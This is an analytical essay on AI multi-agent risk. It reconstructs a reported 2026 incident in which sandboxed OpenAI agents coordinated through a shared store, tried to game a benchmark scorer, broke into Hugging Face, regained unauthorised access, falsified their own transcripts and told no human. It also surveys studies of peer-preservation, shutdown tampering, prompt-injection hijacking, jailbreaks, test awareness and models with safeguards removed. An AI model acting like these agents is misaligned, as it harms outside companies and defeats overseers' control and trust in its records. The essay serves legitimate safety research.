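In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how they came to work together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day, 26 August, and that report also covers the months before the attack.

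### How 1,200 isolated agents met

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent has to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no access to the flag, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sandbox.

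All the sandboxes drew software from a shared store. Agents that were stuck searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents at work. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used the store to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

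Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 that joined were 6 percent. They weren't a random sample, since 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 22 percent that no model has solved. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

Agents in training had also been leaving each other notes in the same store since May, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced such behaviour. It believes the habit grew out of legitimate training in which models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased all the old messages. The models still had the habit, though, and new agents that started work the following evening had a board running within a day.

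About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who gave the orders?

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores almost at once. Instead, they spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and agents that joined later picked up the mistaken belief from the board.

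About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and far more of its budget left. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July, as other coordinators took over. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

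Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so the coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking the risk. Several agents crashed or cut off their own runs this way. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on.

The agents also made rules for the files and tools they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file or tool, call a hold on changes, or veto another agent's plan. When one owner stopped answering and its file disappeared, a teammate with a backup announced a countdown to restoring it, and did so when no agent vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

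At other times the agents were poorly organised. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work during a hold. When their machines kept restarting, the agents confidently announced theories based on very little data, and some rushed their plans because of a wrong prediction.

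Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. But by 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way past the scorer they imagined. The investigators also can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### From a cheating project to a break-in

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent extracted private data from the company's servers. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds dropped their other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent took part, though some only briefly. In under 13 hours, according to OpenAI, the agents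 went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computer clusters. They also copied private code and data.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's eleven most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This does not show that the group collapsed because it lost its leaders, since it lost many ordinary members at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped to trick the scorer.

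On 13 July, the remaining agents, including a new coordinator, gained administrator access to OpenAI's own software store. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain that access. Agents could therefore use what an earlier group had learned without ever interacting with that group.

Agents also falsified records of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, apparently always as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Either OpenAI missed these cases, or its graders and monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people,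 but a falsified transcript could still mislead a person who relied on it.

### A shared goal, helpfulness or a plan?

Agents might act together because each wants the same thing, because they are inclined to help each other, or because they have a plan of their own that goes beyond the task. Karnofsky's argument depends on agents having such a plan. To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI read the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

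| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

A shared goal explains most of this. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped nearly every agent on the board, so an agent that cared only about its own task still had a reason to join. Around 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on solutions. Neither motive involves a grudge against Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to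 break things".

Self-interest doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own runs so that others could learn something. But many of them had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing its task, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of N peers by d each. If it values a peer's success at w times its own, it should make the sacrifice when

w × N × d > p

In a hypothetical case, an agent with a 2 percent chance of success should give up that chance to raise the chances of 300 peers by one percentage point each if w is above 0.7 percent. If its own chance were 50 percent, w would have to be above 17 percent. The recruiters mostly approached agents with low chances, many of which were near the end of their budgets or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own version minutes before submitting,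 because it thought the result wasn't worth the risk to its task. The sacrifices show that agents were willing to help, but not that they were strongly loyal.

A researcher pointed out to the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, so some of them may have treated requests on the board as instructions to follow. Testing this was outside the scope of the investigation.

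Neither report gives evidence of a standing plan. The agents were trying to pass a test, and many joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. But some did work that would make the group more capable in general, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. That aim could continue after the test ended. If a group organised like this one tried to fool human investigators instead of a scorer, it could use the same division of labour to hide unauthorised agents inside the company and recruit later models. The agents of 19 July used their predecessors' work even without such a plan.

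### Why did nobody raise the alarm?

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could use a hijacked email account to write to a dataset's owner, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering.

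None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and one noted that it had no user to tell. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of them all staying silent would be about 6 in a million. Either their chance of speaking up was far lower than 1 percent, or they stayed silent for a shared reason, such as having no obvious way to report. OpenAI could find out which by repeating the test with a clear reporting channel. Until then, a company shouldn't count on some copies of a model to report the others.

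### How much did the investigators see?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7–13 July and left the agents' prompt out of its own report. The agreed period actually began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues supply some of the missing detail about the prompt, reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and claimed that any other approach would fail. This makes it less likely that the agents thought cheating was part of the exercise.

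The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact anything that wasn't public. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also admit that they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in when making some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Their first 285 or so transcripts held only about 30 percent of the attack-related activity, but the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. When they picked 100 messages at random, they could trace 99 to an agent in the set. Missing records are therefore unlikely to change the estimate of how many agents took part that week.

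A bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators worry that it exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. They also can't rule out that Sol deceived them. The message counts came from simple text patterns, so they are more reliable than the table of motives, which the investigators had no time to check carefully.

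OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident, so outsiders can't run experiments on it, such as testing whether its copies would have cooperated under a different prompt. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold with the prompt and software it uses for customers.

### Would a rival's model have joined?

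The case supports the unity assumption for one developer's models. The agents shared dispositions and a mistaken belief, and for a few days hundreds of them put a common project ahead of their separate tasks. It also supports part of the competition assumption, because interaction among agents harmed a company that none of them meant to harm. But there was little rivalry among the agents, and their behavior was what Hammond and colleagues call collusion. The case provides no evidence about leads, compounding or divergence.

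The attack also doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini would have joined. About 35 of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, so agents running on different models did cooperate, but OpenAI had trained both models. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Another company's model might have understood less, or objected more, as Claude Fable did in the small test of agents at a protected boundary.

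A rival's model might also have been able to join. Nothing on the board checked who had built an agent, and a signature proved only that two messages came from the same agent. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Some agents in this incident shared files through outside services, where a different company's agents might have found them. Researchers could test whether agents from several developers would cooperate by giving them the same impossible tasks and a shared place to write, then counting how many join, how many refuse and how many tell a human.

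## Do American and Chinese models serve different ends?

American and Chinese models offer the best test of the divergence assumption, which holds that systems from different developers or states pursue different ends. The two countries are rivals, and their developers work under very different laws. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warned that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

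Suppose a company in Taiwan uses a Chinese model to look after its servers. The model might refuse to discuss whether Taiwan is a country, or say that Taiwan belongs to China. The company may dislike both responses, but neither endangers its servers. It has a much bigger problem if the model leaves a security hole open because its own goals favour China, or takes orders from a Chinese official. Refusals, opinions, goals and obedience are easy to lump together as "Chinese values", but only goals and obedience could make the model work for a rival of its user. Researchers have measured these two much less than refusals and opinions.

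### What won't Chinese models say?

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to iHLS, CAISI asked them 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI later used a larger set of questions on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

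CAISI isn't a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the findings as "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the counts wrong, but testing only for Chinese narratives can't show whether models also repeat American ones.

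*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports much higher numbers, based on human review of four models' Chinese-language answers to the same 32 sensitive prompts. Alibaba's Qwen used the party's framing in 94 percent of its answers and DeepSeek in 78 percent. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 prompts accurately in English, including questions about the Tiananmen massacre, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. Part of the gap between the 78 percent for DeepSeek and CAISI's 12 percent is probably because the reviewers counted slanted framing, while CAISI counted specific misleading claims. An answer can be slanted without containing any of those claims.

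Refusals are harder to interpret than answers, because a model may refuse a political request to avoid spreading propaganda or to avoid the subject. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates these reasons with 50 true claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on requests about these claims than on other political requests. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests about these claims (83 percent) than with other political requests (70 percent). Censorship explained part of the apparent caution about propaganda in the benchmark's scores for two Chinese developers. Chinese origin isn't the only possible cause of such a pattern. In *Detection Is Cheap*, Amazon's Nova also treated the Chinese topics differently, by 38 percentage points, possibly because of patterns in its training data.

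Downloading a model avoids the filters on its developer's servers but not any censorship in its weights. Chinese chat services use filters that sometimes block an answer after the model has written most of it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) counts a block by the developer's platform as a refusal, which is a fair measure of what users experience but doesn't show how the model would answer elsewhere. Some of the censorship is clearly in the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to agreement with the Chinese government, and its experiments strengthen and weaken this pattern to see how the answers change.

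Retraining removes such censorship in some cases and not in others. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence, so it has an interest in finding such influence. But in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) described a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

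### Do they have different opinions?

Most studies of models' opinions question the models directly, but small changes in wording can change the answers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using up to six languages per model. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They then averaged the ratings for figures who shared a tag, such as support for the European Union. The researchers work in Belgium and Spain, so they had less at stake in a comparison of American and Chinese models than CAISI did.

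American models writing in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison varies both the language and the developer's country, and the same model gave different ratings in different languages. The main difference Buyl and colleagues found, between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation and roughly separated prompts in Western languages from the rest. If a model had a fixed aim of promoting China, we would expect it to do so in English too.

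The models' views varied by developer as well as by country. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Alibaba's model was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues think Baidu was catering to its home market and Alibaba to customers abroad, but they didn't establish what caused these differences. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

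Chinese and American models also agree on a good deal. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares DeepSeek's moral judgements with those of four American models. DeepSeek differed most on Mandarin questions about institutional issues such as corruption. This looks more like moderation of sensitive topics than a separate morality, because the five models' Mandarin answers otherwise leaned towards a Western moral baseline.

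### Do more capable models want the same things?

Training on similar text by similar methods could make all models' preferences alike. Chinese developers' use of American models' outputs would strengthen this effect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One of their examples of an outcome is "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices:

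P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in value into a probability. If outcome x is worth 1 more than y on average and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. A model is incoherent if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce such a loop in 25 percent of triples, but the largest models did so in under 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also report that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, which they call utility convergence. If so, the divergence assumption could weaken over time.

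However, coherent answers to short questions may not predict what an agent does during a long task. Buyl and colleagues' objection to direct questions also applies here, although asking in both orders removes one source of error. Most of the team works at the Center for AI Safety, which was founded to reduce AI risks and has a stake in showing that models' values deserve attention.

A deeper problem is that agents with the same preferences can still conflict. Two models that both prefer to receive the parrot would look identical in this study, but if there is only one parrot, they can't both get it. Similarly, an American and a Chinese model that both ranked "the government I serve gets its way" first would score as perfectly similar. Convergence would count strongly against the divergence assumption only if models agreed on outcomes described without "you" or "I", such as which country controls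 a particular island.

### What do they do in the same situation?

The best way to compare the goals of American and Chinese agents is to put them in the same situation and watch what they do. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested five American models and three Chinese ones (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1) this way. It reports that all eight disobeyed their users to protect another AI, at rates of up to 99 percent in some conditions. They tampered with shutdown mechanisms, and some pretended to comply when they expected monitoring. They protected even an AI that they recognised as uncooperative.

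This suggests that models from both countries share a tendency to disobey, whatever its cause. It doesn't show whether they have national loyalties, because the scenario didn't set one country against another. Researchers could test for such loyalties with the same design by making the threatened AI American in half the runs and Chinese in the other half. A model with a national loyalty should protect AIs from its own country more often.

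Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment" covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. According to the company's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when that was necessary to reach their goals. Anthropic had a commercial reason to point out that the behaviour wasn't specific to Claude, though it also published Claude's blackmail attempt.

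Newer models may behave differently. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the scenarios 48 times with four American models. They refused the espionage every time, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while refusing. But the scenarios had been public for a year, so the models may have recognised them, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public tests. It included no Chinese models, so its results don't show how the two countries' newer models compare.

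### Whom do they obey?

CAISI's most alarming results about DeepSeek concern agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email, website or other data that an agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

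This is a serious weakness, but it isn't loyalty to China, since anyone can write the hidden instructions. As far as the test shows, a DeepSeek agent would follow an American spy's instructions as readily as a Chinese one's. The same model was also too obedient to its users. CAISI found that it answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when the user applied a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These weaknesses aren't a fixed feature of Chinese models, because GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust to both kinds of attack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

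Chinese law gives the state power over developers. *Bilingual Bias* traces censorship in Chinese models to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules on online content from 2020, which require companies to filter content and punish those that don't. China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". These rules explain much of what Chinese models refuse to say. The National Intelligence Law matters more for obedience to the state because, as War on the Rocks notes, it requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work.

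But the intelligence law binds the company, and what the company can do depends on who runs the model. If DeepSeek runs it, officials could demand a customer's data or tell the company to change the model's instructions. The House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) claimed that DeepSeek's app already sends users' data to China. If the customer runs the weights on its own server, officials can influence only what the developer trained into the model before release. The China specialist Samm Sacks therefore argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, as Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported. She is right about data and about orders given after release, but owning the server doesn't protect the customer from a flaw already in the weights.

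The American government mostly uses its buying power. Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An American developer can ignore these standards if it is willing to lose federal customers, but a Chinese developer must follow China's content rules to offer a public service at home. Buyl and colleagues had warned that neutrality rules invite political abuse, because people disagree about what counts as neutral.

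The US government also sorts models by origin. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies and the two committee chairmen want the government to stop using all Chinese-developed models. The coding company Cursor, which built a model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes the competing Grok models, so security may not be the only motive.

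These rules show that each government wants to influence the models its citizens use, and that the US government distrusts models built under Chinese law. They are good evidence that the developers have different principals, but they don't show that any model has put a state's interests ahead of its user's.

### Has any model worked for a state against its user?

The two House committees warned that Chinese models may behave in ways ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and noted that any AI system could have hidden problems. The committees' strongest concrete example is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. As the committees describe it, the model did what its operator wanted, which is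 dangerous but doesn't involve a hidden loyalty.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a November 2025 report from CrowdStrike, an American security company. It said DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tibet. A Tibetan organisation could therefore get less secure software than another customer without any warning, which would harm a user the Chinese state regards as an opponent. But CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage, and any hacker who found such flaws could exploit them.

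The lack of a clearer case is weak evidence that none exists. If a model sabotaged one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would have less than a 10 percent chance of catching it, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 tasks. If it sabotaged only defence companies, a test that included none would find nothing. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models recognised safety tests and adjusted their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the lab's measure of test awareness. This behaviour does not require loyalty to a state, but it also makes a clean test result less reassuring.

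Companies can protect themselves without settling the question. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which helps whether the model is disloyal or badly made. Grok 3's instruction about Musk and Trump showed that the same precaution makes sense with American models.

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in shows that a model's nationality may matter little to the person running it. According to the Atlantic Council, models hosted by others blocked the company's attempts to investigate. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts that Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where it successfully analysed the intrusion. The model served its user, but China had no obvious stake in the case, so it wasn't a hard test of loyalty.

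The divergence assumption therefore has much better support for principals than for models. American and Chinese developers have different owners and follow different content rules, but nobody has shown that their models pursue different national goals when they act. Rival states could still use obedient models against each other, and both could use the same model if its weights are open.

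## Are modified open-weight models a diverse population?

More than a thousand Hugging Face accounts have published modified open-weight models that appear to have weaker safeguards or none. If each modified model were a different kind of AI, these models would be the most distributed part of the field.

### How many are there?

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, a site with over 2 million models, for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that the publisher had weakened their safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, while one ordinary small model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

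The repository and download counts are both approximate. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may have kept their safeguards. The search would also miss models whose publishers don't advertise that they removed safeguards. One person can download a model many times, for example on each new rented machine.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted more models, 11,598, because they included original models that never had safeguards. The number of new models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, for a total of about 179 million, but ten models account for nearly half of the total. Most of those ten are developers' own releases rather than modified versions.

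Most publishers of modified models seem to be individuals or small teams. The largest account, which appears to belong to one person, hosts 1,593 of the repositories Sokhansanj studied and receives 21.5 percent of the downloads. The top 20 accounts receive 85.8 percent. Hugging Face could therefore cut off most of the current supply by closing 20 accounts, but probably not for long, since anyone with a copy of a model can republish it. A third of the models Lin and colleagues found had already spread to at least one of five other sites.

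### What differs between them?

The clearest difference between a modified model and its original is how often they refuse requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Some of the smaller modified models complied as often as much larger ones.

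Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything new and seems to reduce its ability only slightly. About 3 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unmodified models. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, made its own altered version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic could weaken the refusals while the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

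Many repositories hold only a compressed version of another model, which takes up less memory but otherwise behaves much like the full-size one. These make up at least 47.5 percent of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data that could be classified. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the descent of 1.86 million Hugging Face models of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with removing safeguards. In one of their examples, an IBM model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies and five retrained versions.

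Laufer and colleagues also found that models from the same family have more similar descriptions than random pairs do. Two modified versions of the same original had more similar descriptions than a version and its original, perhaps because publishers tend to make the same changes and use the same templates. The study didn't compare the models' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the models would make the same choices.

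In Sokhansanj's test, modified versions of Western models complied more often with requests that break Chinese rules than with requests that break European ones. Modified DeepSeek models did the reverse, complying with 74 percent of the requests that break Chinese rules and 80 percent of those that break European ones. The original developer's training therefore seems to still affect behaviour after modification, but the evidence is weak. The test covered only 20 models, with just a few in each family, so one unusual model could produce such a difference.

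Some publishers change more than a model's refusals, for example by adapting it for fictional role-play. A better test of diversity would measure whether two modified Llama models share more mistakes than a modified Llama and a modified Qwen do. If they shared many more, most of the population's diversity would come from its original models.

### How many families does this amount to?

Suppose we pick two modified models at random. The chance that both come from the same family is the sum of the squared shares of all the families, and dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of families (the inverse Simpson index):

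effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Four families of equal size give a result of 4. If one family has 97 percent of the models and the other three have 1 percent each, the result is 1.06, because the three small families add little to it.

Sokhansanj's data give the real shares for the repositories whose family could be identified. The last column treats "other" as one family, but splitting it into many would change the results by less than 0.05.

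| Repositories created | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi | Other | Effective families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of February 2025 | 65.7% | 16.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.1 |
| March to September 2025 | 45.0% | 32.1% | 11.9% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 3.1 |

Thousands of modified models therefore amount to about three families. The effective number of families rose in 2025, mainly because publishers turned from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Lin and colleagues' data, which record each model's architecture instead of its family, give a similar result of 2.8 to 2.9 effective architectures. Of the 5,294 models, 2,820 used the Llama architecture, 1,158 used Mistral, 553 used Qwen2, and the rest used 64 rarer architectures.

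The result depends on what counts as a family. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are separately trained models, and so are Qwen 2 and Qwen 3. If Llama's 45 percent were split equally among three generations and Qwen's 32.1 percent between two, the effective number would be about 7. Counting by architecture can also hide diversity, since a company can train its own model from scratch using Llama's design. Both datasets end in 2025, so they miss Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A fair estimate of the effective number might be anywhere from three to ten, but not in the thousands.

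The same formula works for publishers. Weighted by downloads, the 1,303 accounts amount to at most 11 of equal size.

These low numbers weaken one argument that having many AIs is safer. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each system has an independent ten percent chance of being aligned. A population of 8,608 independent systems would almost certainly include some aligned ones, but with three independent families the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. The number of independent families may be even lower than three, because models from different companies share many errors. If one family has a hidden flaw that survives modification, thousands of versions have it too, and the developer can't recall them.

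Low diversity also helps defenders. They can test GLM-5.3 with its refusals disabled and learn most of what they need to know about how well its modified versions can hack, without testing each one.

### Many users, but no contest between AIs

The people who run these models are much more diverse than the models. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted language-model services reachable from the public internet. Most of these probably run unmodified models, and one operator can run several, so this isn't a count of people with modified models. It also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately. Some were open to unauthorised use, so a stranger could become a principal without owning any hardware.

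These users have no common plan, and nothing in the evidence suggests that their models have one. A modified model mostly does what its user asks, including things the original would have refused. The danger therefore fits a multipolar model in which many people misuse AI better than one in which AIs fight each other. A rough way to write it is

expected successful attacks = people who can run the model × share who try × chance of success per attempt

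Suppose 100,000 people can run a model, ten of them each try to do serious harm once a year, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. On average, one attempt succeeds every two years. If a new open-weight model raises the chance to 50 percent, the same ten people succeed five times a year on average. They don't need to coordinate or improve the model, because one developer's release has made all of them more capable at once.

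Users also don't always need a modified model to misuse open weights. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 can help develop cyberattacks even with its original safeguards in place. The number of modified models is therefore a poor measure of how many people misuse open weights.

### What have people done with them?

Early criminal services gained little from open models. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found that two open models without safeguards were worse at writing malicious code and phishing messages than two older OpenAI models that also lacked safeguards.

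By 2025, misuse had become easier to find. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications and 229 programs on GitHub that used models without safeguards, along with 32 listings on three underground forums. Many of the applications offered erotic role-play or unrestricted chat. Others offered help with hacking, and some seemed to generate sexual material involving children. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid a monthly subscription. These counts measure what people offered and discussed, but only partly measure the resulting harm.

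Private use is much harder to study, because the developer can't see what people ask a model on their own computers. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* offers only anecdotes. One, from the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, is about someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing. The claim could be a boast, and it doesn't show that the model gave useful help. The South Korean bank break-ins are a more serious case, but the available account doesn't indicate that anyone had modified the DeepSeek model involved.

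The harm documented so far is real but far from catastrophic. This is only weak evidence about how many people have tried something worse, because private use is invisible. It is better evidence that nobody has succeeded on a large scale, since a very large attack would be hard to miss.

### How much did the Firefox result change?

The strongest evidence about what open weights could add comes from an Epoch AI experiment, not from criminals. The experiment tested whether models could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks before users received the fixes. GLM-5.3 succeeded on all six Firefox releases tested. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

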